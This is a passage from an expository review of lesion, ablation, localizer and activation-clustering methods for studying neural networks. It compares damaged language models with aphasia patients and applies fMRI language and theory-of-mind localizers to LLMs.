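The obvious remedy is to remove groups of parts together. Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once in a model with 7 billion parameters, because damaging any single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one of the MLP matrices made the model repeat itself in a loop in 41% of its answers. Damaging the attention "key" matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, led to loops in 2% of answers, close to the rate in the undamaged model.

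There are far too many groups to test them all. The 3,072 MLP neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Small form more than 10⁹⁰⁰. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members, condenses them into one number per unit. Start with every unit off, switch the units on in some order, and credit each one with the change in performance when its turn comes. Unit i's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

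φᵢ = average of [v(earlier units and i) − v(earlier units)]

Here v is the network's performance with only those units on. Researchers estimate the average from a random sample of orders. For max(a, b), the first unit to come on gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. This corrects the impression that neither matters. For min(a, b), the second unit gets all the credit, but the values are again ½ each. A Shapley value alone can't distinguish a redundant unit from an indispensable one, so the results of the single and joint removals are worth keeping.

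In these examples the spare unit is active all along. A later layer can also change its output in response to damage. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind ablated attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer than it had before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Suppose one layer adds 3 points to the right answer's score and a later one adds 1. If the later layer adds 3 once the first is removed, the score falls only from 4 to 3, so the first layer appears to contribute 1 point instead of 3. To measure its full contribution, the researcher has to keep the later layers' activations at their original values.

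The model had trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious explanation for its tolerance of damage. It compensated within a single pass through the network, with its weights fixed, whereas a stroke patient's recovery involves relearning.

Very small networks have the opposite problem. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. In the smaller network, many single connections contributed more than the sum they fed into, because large positive and negative contributions cancelled out. Removing one of these connections could therefore change the output greatly, and the network could appear specialised in almost any direction. Avoiding this required tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed for the task.

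### Double dissociation

If damage to a part harms one ability more than another, the part may serve that ability, or the ability may be more fragile. Bullinaria trained networks on items that followed a rule and on exceptions to it, then damaged them without targeting any specific part. Removing random units, removing random connections and shrinking all the weights had much the same effect. The networks lost exceptions before regular items of the same frequency, and rare items before common ones. The items they had learned first and best lasted longest.

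Neuropsychologists therefore look for patients with opposite deficits. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. A common explanation is that the brain has one route for applying spelling rules and another for looking up whole words. Tim Shallice examined this kind of inference in a 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. It can be set out as follows:

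1. One patient does much better on task 1 than on task 2, and another patient does much better on task 2 than on task 1.
2. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the harder task would suffer more in both patients.
3. Damage removes parts of the normal system and does not create new ones.
4. Only a system with separate modules for the two tasks can fail in both ways.
5. The normal system therefore has separate modules for the two tasks.

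The second premise fails if the two patients differ mainly in how severely they are injured. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while a severely injured patient scores 20% and 40%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both. Damage to a single resource used by both tasks could produce this pattern if performance on task 1 holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Shallice warned against inferring modules from such cases. The inference requires each patient to outperform the other on one task, as KT and WB do.

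The fourth premise is the weakest. Shallice himself listed systems without modules that can produce double dissociations. The visual cortex, for example, contains a continuous map of the visual field. Damage to different parts of the map can blind a person to different areas of the field, though no border separates them. But Shallice knew of no case in which two lesions to a properly distributed network, one that spreads each item over many units, had produced a strong double dissociation.

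In 1995, David Plaut used a neural network to try to explain two patients with opposite reading impairments. CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The network, which Plaut had built with Shallice, had learned to read 40 words. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with small hidden layers between them. Ten more "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a rough pattern towards the nearest learned meaning.

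Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the clean-up loop and depended less on the direct connections. Every word used both sets of connections, and neither set was a module for abstract or concrete words. Random lesions within either set could also produce either deficit, so two patients with opposite problems might have damage to the same pathway.

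*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* develops that last possibility using a network with only one route, and treats the network's apparent double dissociations as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose damage affects two tasks equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. Among 200 patients, about five will score more than 30 points higher on the first task, and about five will score more than 30 points higher on the second. If researchers publish only these striking cases, the literature will contain a double dissociation.

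In a less accidental example, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form the past tense of regular and irregular verbs under three conditions.

| Training condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections missing from the start | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missing from 60% of the examples it should appear in | 38% | 97% |

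The third condition simulates a child who often fails to hear the "-ed". It damages only the examples the network learns from, not the network itself, yet the two deficits together look like evidence for separate systems for rules and exceptions.

Bullinaria disputes how much Plaut's result changes. The two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of words, so whether they count as modules depends partly on how "module" is defined. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had found only one-sided dissociations in fully distributed networks that were large enough. Bullinaria later obtained a double dissociation, but only by making irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones and carefully choosing the type and amount of damage. Real languages may have a similar balance, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

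A double dissociation shows that the two tasks depend unequally on something, but not that anything is devoted to one task. In Plaut's network, the tasks depended unequally on two sets of connections, and in McClelland and Lupyan's, on the number of connections and the quality of the examples. A double dissociation can also count against particular models. Chater notes that WB's kind of deficit is hard for some network models of reading to reproduce, but thinks each such case needs to be judged on its merits, together with other evidence.

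The inference can be stronger in an artificial network, because the researcher can choose the lesion before seeing any results and repeat it on other parts. Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a network that learned from rewards to combine skills it already had. Removing units that encoded an action's expected reward slowed this learning, while removing other units did not. Comparing the results with random lesions of the same size addresses the bell-curve objection but not Plaut's, because damaging a part that serves both tasks can still have a reliable, selective effect.

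### Damaged models and stroke patients

In 2026 several teams compared the errors of damaged language models with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. If similar errors come from similarly organised systems, 150 years of clinical records could help researchers explain artificial networks.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, used records from 214 patients who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences. They compared them with LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes both pictures and text:

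1. They fitted regressions that predict the damage to each of 24 brain regions from the proportions of a patient's different types of error.
2. They damaged one layer of the model at a time, gave it the same tests and sorted its errors into the same types.
3. They entered the model's error proportions into the regressions, as if it were a patient, to get a predicted brain lesion.
4. They compared this prediction with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with the averages of five random patients.

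The matched patients' lesions were closer to the prediction than the random patients' lesions in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence conditions, where chance would give 50%. The advantage was small, as the correlation between predicted and real lesions was higher for the matched patients by an average of 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

These percentages are weak evidence about the language model, which enters the comparison only through its error proportions. If somebody invented a plausible set of proportions, the regressions would return a lesion typical of patients who make such errors, and the five most similar patients would tend to have such lesions. Invented proportions should therefore beat random patients too, as long as the regressions work. A better control would run invented error profiles through the same steps.

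In another result from Fridriksson and colleagues, errors of meaning predicted damage in a lower ("ventral") pathway of the brain, and errors of sound predicted damage in an upper ("dorsal") one, as in patients. They acknowledge the related problem that this division may come from the patient data used to fit the regressions. Two members of the team own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

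Some of the same researchers tried to reproduce the errors of individual patients. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged the same model in 4,000 ways, with 50 random versions of each. For 97.8% of 278 patients, at least one damaged version matched the patient in six or more of seven response categories, within the variation expected when a patient retakes the test.

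A close match is not surprising with 200,000 versions to choose from. When the team drew only five of the 4,000 settings at a time, they found a close match for 34.9% of patients. Five artificial profiles, with each category's count drawn independently, matched 25.8% of patients. The damaged model combines errors in a somewhat more patient-like way than chance would, but most of the 97.8% match rate comes from the size of the search. Confining the damage to units picked by a localizer made almost no difference.

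The damage itself is also unlike a stroke. Both studies multiplied each affected weight by a random factor:

w′ = w(1 + ε)

In the naming study, ε had a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0, so 18–31% of the affected weights changed sign. A stroke kills neurons but does not turn excitatory connections into inhibitory ones. The two studies also differ on where the model is fragile. Fridriksson and colleagues found the early layers relatively robust, while Yang and colleagues found that damage to the first layer cut naming accuracy to 20%, compared with 72% for the last layer.

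Matching proportions is a lenient test because two systems can make the same number of each type of error on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore compared LLaVA with 88 patients picture by picture. They predicted that errors of meaning would match but errors of sound would not, because the model selects pieces of written words rather than assembling sounds.

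| Type of response | Example | Rank correlation across 175 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" for a cat | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning | "dog" for a cat | 0.32 |
| Real word with a similar sound | "mat" for a cat | 0.11 |
| Made-up word with a similar sound | "sheeb" for a sheep | 0.35 |
| Made-up word with a different sound | "sassd" for a tractor | 0.08 |

The correlations for similar-sounding real words and for unrelated made-up words were not significant, as predicted. The other three categories, which the table leaves out, did match. Similar-sounding made-up words fit the theory poorly because they matched despite resembling the target in sound, though the team had made no firm prediction for them. It is also unclear how much the agreement on difficult pictures reveals about organisation. Stethoscopes and microscopes were hard for both the model and the patients, but in Bullinaria's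 networks rare items are lost first after almost any damage. Patients and models could share that tendency because both were exposed to "stethoscope" less often than "cat".

Even when the model and a patient make the same type of error, the causes may differ. Fridriksson and colleagues point out that patients often fail to answer because they can't retrieve a word or its sounds. The model usually fails to answer under extreme damage, perhaps because its whole process of generating text has broken down.

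Damaged models can differ from patients in more ways when they produce connected speech. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025) introduces a text-based test because standard clinical tests assume kinds of deficit that text-only models can't have. Roll and colleagues used this battery to compare the output of their damaged models with 6,000 human samples, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. All the symptoms they looked for appeared in the models, but in different proportions. Repetitive loops occurred in 43.4% of the models' answers and 10.9% of the human samples, while difficulty finding words occurred in 0.3% and 22.2% respectively. In a subset that experts had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model outputs did. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes depend heavily on how a system learns and processes language, and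 don't appear in every damaged language system.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) searched for lesions that produce a chosen syndrome, such as Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. For each of 11 models, the study silenced one attention head at a time while the model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. Attention heads are the parallel parts that make up each attention layer. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts scored each answer. The search then silenced the highest-scoring heads together, adding more until the classifier gave the target type a probability above one half, and restored any that weren't needed.

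The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, each of which targeted Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type. The study concludes that a model's language functions are separable but heavily entangled, and its evidence for entanglement is good. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across all such pairs, they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like as well.

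The evidence for separability is much weaker, because the syndromes did not carry over to other prompts. When the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions answered different questions, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended syndrome, although their language was clearly worse in general. A lesion to a grammar system should impair grammar in any story. These lesions seem to be combinations of heads whose removal happened to make one answer resemble the intended syndrome, which is always a risk when a search optimises for the result it is supposed to explain.

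The study had more success by adding a direction to the residual stream of an undamaged model. The direction was the difference between the model's average activations on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers. On new prompts, adding it produced the intended type of aphasic speech in 67 of 153 answers. The models therefore encode something that distinguishes patients' speech from that of healthy speakers. But a model can imitate aphasic speech while its own ability to produce language is intact.

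## Locating a function with contrasting stimuli

Researchers can use a localizer to choose which part of a network to damage before they measure behaviour. They record activity during two sets of stimuli that ideally differ only in how much they engage the function of interest, and pick the parts that respond more strongly to one set. Searching instead for a lesion that produces the intended symptom is risky, because the lesion may produce it only on the prompt used in the search.

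### Finding the language network in a brain

Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published the standard localizer for language in 2010. A person lies in an fMRI scanner and reads sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* gives as examples "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country" and a list that begins "u bizby acworrily midaral". Each sentence or list has twelve items, shown one at a time for 450 milliseconds, and the person presses a button at the end. Both conditions involve seeing and reading letters and pressing a button, so subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences removes most of that activity. The remaining activity should come from understanding words and grammar.

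The exact position of the language regions varies from person to person, so averaging a group's scans voxel by voxel would blur them. Researchers instead start with five broad areas where most people in a large independent sample showed the effect. Within each area, they select the 10% of the individual's voxels that respond most to language, which *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* describes as the standard approach. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* found much the same regions in any one person across six versions of the task. Comparing natural speech with acoustically degraded speech also picks out these regions, according to *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*.

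Other experiments support the claim that these regions serve only language, which the localizer alone can't establish. The regions respond weakly to arithmetic and music, and understanding computer code relies mainly on other parts of the brain. Some people with damage confined to the language regions have lost much of their language but can still calculate and work out what others believe.

### The same contrast in a language model

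AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the human localizer to language models with few changes:

1. They gave the model 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words from the human experiments, cut to at most 12 tokens so that the two kinds had similar lengths.
2. After each transformer block, they recorded the size of every residual-stream coordinate at the last token, ignoring its sign.
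3. For each unit, they calculated how reliably its activation was larger for sentences than for non-words.
4. They kept the 1% of units with the highest scores and called them the model's language network.
5. They set those units to zero and tested the model's language.

The score in step 3 is the t-statistic from Welch's t-test:

t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_N²/n_N)

Here m is the unit's mean activation, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of stimuli, for sentences (S) and non-words (N). If a unit averages 1.2 on 240 sentences and 1.0 on 240 non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, its t is 0.2/√(0.25/240 + 0.25/240), or about 4.4.

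Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, giving 131,072 units. The rule selects the top 1%, or 1,310 units, whether or not any are selective. If every t-value were pure noise, the top 1% would still score above about 2.3, and the highest few above 4. The rule used in human studies, which takes the top 10% of voxels, would also select voxels even if none were selective. Evidence for a language network therefore has to come from how the chosen units respond to new stimuli and what happens to the model when they are removed.

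The 131,072 units are also less separate than they sound, because they are the same 4,096 coordinates of one running vector at 32 depths. A coordinate that distinguishes sentences from non-words after block 10 will often still do so after block 11, so the 1,310 units may include the same coordinate many times. Setting a coordinate to zero at one depth erases everything that earlier blocks wrote to it.

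AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models on three collections of language tasks, mostly about grammar. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for four of the models and for all ten.

| Model | Intact | Without 0.125% of units (language) | Without 1% of units (language) | Without 1% of units (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
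| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Average of ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

In Gemma-2B, 0.125% is 46 units, but zeroing them lowered the model's score by 24 points. Without the top 1%, the same model chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Mistral-7B, asked to continue "The quick brown fox", mostly repeated the word "fool".

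The language units also responded to new stimuli much as the human language regions do. Both responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to "Jabberwocky" sentences (grammatical, but with made-up content words), and least to scrambled non-words. The localizer chose units that preferred sentences to non-words, so the top and bottom of this ordering are unsurprising. The responses to scrambled words and Jabberwocky sentences are more informative, as are the units' weaker responses to equations and C++ code, because the localizer used none of these stimuli to choose units.

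In a third test, a regression predicted activity in the human language network from a sample of the model's units. Small samples of language units predicted it better than random samples of the same size, but the advantage shrank as the samples grew. At 1% of the model's units, the size of the largest lesions, the advantage was not significant in either of two fMRI datasets. A large enough random sample probably contains most of the same information.

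A localizer study can support three separate claims. The selection is stable if new stimuli pick out mostly the same units. The units have a causal effect if ablating them harms the task more than ablating suitable control units does. They are specific if ablating them leaves other abilities largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues have strong evidence of a causal effect, at least compared with random units, and the units' responses to new sentences are indirect evidence of stability. They do not show specificity because, as they acknowledge, a model without its language units can't understand the instructions for any task given in words. They therefore could not test whether the model can lose language and still reason, as humans can.

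### Outlier units

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, propose a different explanation for the language deficits. Language models have a few outlier units, whose activations can be up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Storing these activations less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation will tend to pick these units because their activations are so large. They also argue that zeroing the units, which can set them to a value they never normally take, will damage the model regardless of the units' function.

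The second half of this argument has good support. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that setting a model's outlier coordinates to zero greatly reduced accuracy in most of the models tested. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates in the last layer never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Gemma-2B's results also fit. Removing a random 0.5% of its units lowered its score by less than one point on average, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine, which would be expected if some of the larger samples happened to include a unit essential to the model.

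The first half is weaker, because size alone does not raise a unit's t. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference and the standard deviations by 20, so t stays the same. To be selected, an outlier would have to respond differently to sentences and non-words, but it might do so for reasons that have little to do with grammar. The outliers in the 2025 study mostly favoured very common words such as "the" and "and", and a model probably assigns these words a higher probability after part of a real sentence than after a string of non-words. The most direct test would be to remove the known outliers from the list and ablate the rest.

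Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) responded to the worry about outliers with a narrower contrast in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. Their localizers compared grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones, so both sides contained real words. They ran this comparison for 67 grammatical phenomena in English, with 1,000 sentence pairs each, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they split the pairs in half, used each half to find the top 1% of units, and counted the units that appeared in both lists.

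The overlap, averaged over the models, ranged from 63% to 95% depending on the phenomenon. The control used only grammatical sentences, half of them labelled "ungrammatical" at random. The overlap then fell to 1.03%, almost exactly the 1% expected of two random lists. It would have been high if outliers were listed regardless of the contrast.

The selection is therefore stable. But the control can't rule out that some outliers respond to the real contrast, or that the units respond to an accidental difference between the two kinds of sentence. The same templates automatically generated the sentences in both halves of the data. Units for two of the grammatical categories did overlap more than chance with units found using other collections of sentences, so these units are less likely to reflect only quirks of the templates.

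To measure the causal effect, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the pairs to find units, ablated those units and tested the model on the other half.

| Ablation | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.3 points | 1.0 |
| 1% set to zero | 7.6 points | 1.7 |
| 5% set to zero | 15.2 points | 12.7 |
| 1% set to an average | 7.9 points | 5.8 |

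The loss at 1% varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma, 12.7 in Mistral, 0.8 in DeepSeek, and between 3.9 and 5.5 in the other four. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9 points instead of 7.6.

The last row only partly answers the objection to zero ablation. Every ablated unit received the same number, the average over all units in all layers on grammatical sentences, rather than its own average. In five of the seven models, that number is so close to zero that the two ablations had nearly identical effects. The advantage over random units also shrank to about two points.

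Across the 67 phenomena, how consistently the localizer picked the same units was nearly unrelated to how much removing them hurt performance (correlation 0.16, not significant). A localizer can therefore pick the same units reliably even when removing them has little effect.

### One language network or many circuits

In the human brain, the same regions respond to grammar and to word meaning. If language models had a similar network, different grammatical phenomena should share most of their units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found little overlap in general. No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena, and two phenomena from different categories typically shared less than a tenth of their units.

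Agreement was the main exception. Phenomena within determiner–noun agreement ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average, and those within subject–verb agreement shared 40%. Different kinds of agreement shared 15–23% of their units with one another and 6–8% with other phenomena. The agreement units may not respond to grammar alone. The team also replaced a noun or verb to change a sentence's meaning while keeping it grammatical. The units identified this way shared 13% with the agreement units, not far below the overlap between kinds of agreement.

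Languages with similar grammar also shared more agreement units. In Gemma, Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of them, while Tamil and Breton shared none. But this overlap doesn't show what removing one language's units would do. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tested removal in 17 models, ranking neurons by their contribution to the model's output and measuring the damage to each language. When it ranked neurons by the difference in their activations instead, the asymmetry in damage between the languages reversed.

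Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network using circuits. They chose five "formal" tasks, such as subject–verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, and five "functional" ones, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which object is in which box. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. To find one, they ran the model on pairs of inputs that call for different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They estimated each connection's effect on the answer and kept adding the most important ones until the circuit accounted for at least 85% of the model's performance. Their measure is

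F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the model's score on the original input, m_∅ its score on the altered input, and m_C its score when the circuit carries values from the original input and every other connection carries values from the altered one. If those scores are 0.8, −0.8 and 0.56, then F is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85.

They compared circuits by intersection over union, the measure that Network Dissection uses for image regions. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Two circuits of equal size share about 26% of their connections at a score of 0.15 and about 20% at 0.11. The circuits contain only around 1–3% of the model's connections, so nearly all the overlaps were greater than chance. But formal tasks overlapped little more with one another than with functional tasks, which is evidence against a single language network.

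Differences in circuit size limit some of these scores. The agreement circuit has 0.71% of the model's connections, and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects has 3%, so their score could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. Hanna and colleagues also measured how much of each circuit was contained in another, and again found no clear division between formal and functional tasks.

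The result was different when the team ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its performance there with F. The median was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, but 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. Grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks together. The F values are low, but the separation became clearer when the team built circuits from whole components or single units instead of connections. So formal tasks may depend on related mechanisms even though they share few connections.

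The choice of paired inputs limits what either test can show about a general language network. Both inputs are ordinary sentences, and everything outside the circuit still receives normal values from one of them. Components that process both sentences in the same way will have the same activations on each, so they will seem to have no effect. Contrasting sentences with non-words might detect these components. Low overlap between circuits is therefore good evidence against a shared mechanism for the skills tested, but weaker evidence against shared processing required for any sentence.

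### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other human brain networks. The multiple demand network is more active during difficult tasks of many kinds, so they compared hard arithmetic (numbers between 100 and 200) with easy arithmetic (numbers up to 20). The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe or want, so they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story require keeping track of wrong information, but only the false-belief stories require attributing it to a mind.

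The team found signs of specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models, and for theory of mind in four. Removing Phi-3.5-mini's reasoning units lowered its score on mathematics questions from 40% to 32%, while removing random units did not lower it. In Qwen2.5-3B, both ablations lowered the score from 49% to about 40%. On false-belief questions, removing that model's theory of mind units reduced accuracy from 82% to 77%, while removing random units reduced it to 47%. Three of the ten models scored under 30% on the mathematics questions, where guessing gives 25%, so ablation could not have lowered their scores by much.

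A localizer can find a difference that is statistically significant but very small. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applied similar contrasts to a model whose units have positions in simulated tissue. It reports selectivity as d′, the difference between the average responses to two conditions, measured in standard deviations. If responses in both conditions follow bell curves of equal width, d′ determines the probability that a response to the target condition exceeds one to the other condition.

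| Network | d′ | Chance that the target response is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple demand | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | 0.15 | 54% |

All three differences were highly significant, because each test used about 600 units. But a typical response in the theory of mind network barely differs between the two conditions.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), including two members of the original team, then ran a larger test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They studied 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, and removed the top 1% of units by t, the bottom 1% or a random 1%. Across six sets of questions, removing the top units did not harm performance significantly more than removing the bottom or random units. On one set of mathematics questions,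 removing the bottom units did significantly more harm. Units chosen by the arithmetic localizer also mattered more for theory of mind questions than units chosen by the theory of mind localizer.

Jamaa and colleagues misleadingly describe the bottom units as the least active. These units have the lowest t values, and a unit with a t of −10 responds much more to easy arithmetic than to hard arithmetic. A unit that responds equally to both has a t near zero. It is not so strange that the bottom units matter for mathematics, since easy sums are also mathematics, but the result still counts against the localizer, which assumes that the important units are those that respond more to hard problems. The theory of mind finding is more direct evidence that the localizer lacks specificity.

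Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, suspected that ten stories of each kind were too few. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new stimuli, based on earlier brain studies, about false beliefs, economic games, moral responsibility, and irony and deceit. They also changed the selection rule so that a unit had to pass a significance test, corrected for the number of units tested, and the 1% figure became an upper limit. For some contrasts, this rule often selected few units. Their control units were those with t-values closest to zero.

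The selection of units was fairly stable. For three of the eight localizers, units chosen using 90% of the stimuli distinguished the two conditions in the remaining 10% at least nine times out of ten. For stricter localizers, which required a unit to pass every pairwise comparison between target and control conditions, the selected units did so five to seven times out of ten.

Across 20 models, removing the theory of mind units lowered performance on questions about theory of mind and pragmatics, the meaning that depends on context and a speaker's intentions. It did slightly more harm than removing control units. In the team's regression, the loss on theory of mind questions was 0.25, and the difference from the control ablation was 0.06, which suggests that removing control units did roughly three-quarters as much damage. Three of the eight localizers produced most of the difference. The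 localizer built from irony and deceit, which is closest to pragmatics, did not have the expected effect.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the theory of mind units were specific to social reasoning. Removing them did not clearly lower scores on general language tests, which seems to suggest that they matter more for social reasoning than for language. But the estimate for language was uncertain, and a direct comparison found no clear difference between the damage to pragmatics and the damage to language. The units also mattered about as much for tracking which objects are in which boxes. In false-belief stories, somebody usually moves an object while another person is away, so some of these units may track the object rather than anyone's beliefs about it.

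## Grouping inputs by the activations they produce

In activation clustering, the researcher records activation vectors for many inputs, uses an algorithm to group inputs with similar vectors, and then looks at what the members of each group have in common. The researcher doesn't have to choose two contrasting sets of stimuli in advance, as a localizer requires, so the method isn't limited to differences the researcher thought to test.

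### Early trees of letters and words

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, applied this method to NETtalk, a network that took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and was 95% accurate on 1,000 common words. One unit responded only to vowels, but most responded to several kinds of letters or sounds and were hard to describe individually.

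They therefore looked at whole activation vectors. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the hidden activations over the training words. A hierarchical clustering algorithm then built a single tree by repeatedly joining the two closest averages or groups. The tree's main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Below that, vowels were grouped mainly by letter and consonants more by how similar they sounded.

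Three networks trained from different random weights produced nearly the same tree, although their weights were completely different and no unit in one could be matched to a unit in another. Studying single units would have missed this similarity. However, training already required the networks to treat vowels and consonants differently, because the target outputs described vowels by their height and consonants by types such as "stop" and "nasal".

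The network in Elman (1990), *Finding Structure in Time*, learned to predict the next word in simple artificial sentences. Each of its 29 words had an arbitrary code that carried no information about grammar. Its 150 hidden units received the current word and a copy of their own previous activations. Elman recorded 27,354 hidden vectors, averaged them by word and grouped the averages by similarity into a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals.

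Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Since the network had never seen the word, its position can only have come from the contexts in which it appeared.

In a footnote, Elman reports an objection from Tony Plate. The hidden vector depends on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow similar words, so the average vectors for words in a category could be similar "even without learning". Elman responded by clustering all the individual vectors without averaging them. He reports the same tree, with every occurrence of a word on that word's own branch, so the tree is not just a product of averaging. Running the same sentences through an untrained network would test more directly whether the categories depend on learning.

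Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and found that averaging the vectors by the current word separated nouns from verbs poorly, while averaging them by the next word produced much better groups from the same network. They then calculated how often each word followed each other word in the text and clustered those frequencies without using the network. The resulting tree was very similar to the one they had obtained from the network by averaging over the current word. The network had evidently learned these frequencies, but its tree showed little about it beyond what they could have found from the text alone.

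### From activation vectors to groups

The modern procedure has the same basic steps, with more choices at each:

1. Choose the inputs and a layer, and record an activation vector for each input.
2. Put the units on comparable scales if necessary, and reduce long vectors to a few dimensions.
3. Choose a measure of distance between vectors.
4. Choose a clustering algorithm and, if it requires one, the number of groups.
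5. Look at the inputs in each group and try to say what they share.

The choice of distance measure can change which inputs are grouped together. For example, the activation vector (1, 0) is closer in straight-line distance to (0, 1) than to (10, 0), at 1.4 versus 9. Cosine distance compares only directions, so it puts (1, 0) and (10, 0) at a distance of zero. Hierarchical clustering uses a table of the distances between every pair of inputs. Researchers can also use such tables to compare two systems.

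The most common algorithm, k-means, divides the inputs into k groups so as to make this sum as small as possible:

J = sum over all inputs of ‖h − μ‖²

Here h is an input's activation vector and μ is the average vector of its group. The algorithm starts with k guesses for the averages, assigns every input to the nearest one, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. If a unit's activations on four inputs are 1, 2, 9 and 10, then with k = 2 the groups are {1, 2} and {9, 10}. Their averages are 1.5 and 9.5, and J is 4 × 0.5² = 1.

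The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each input, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

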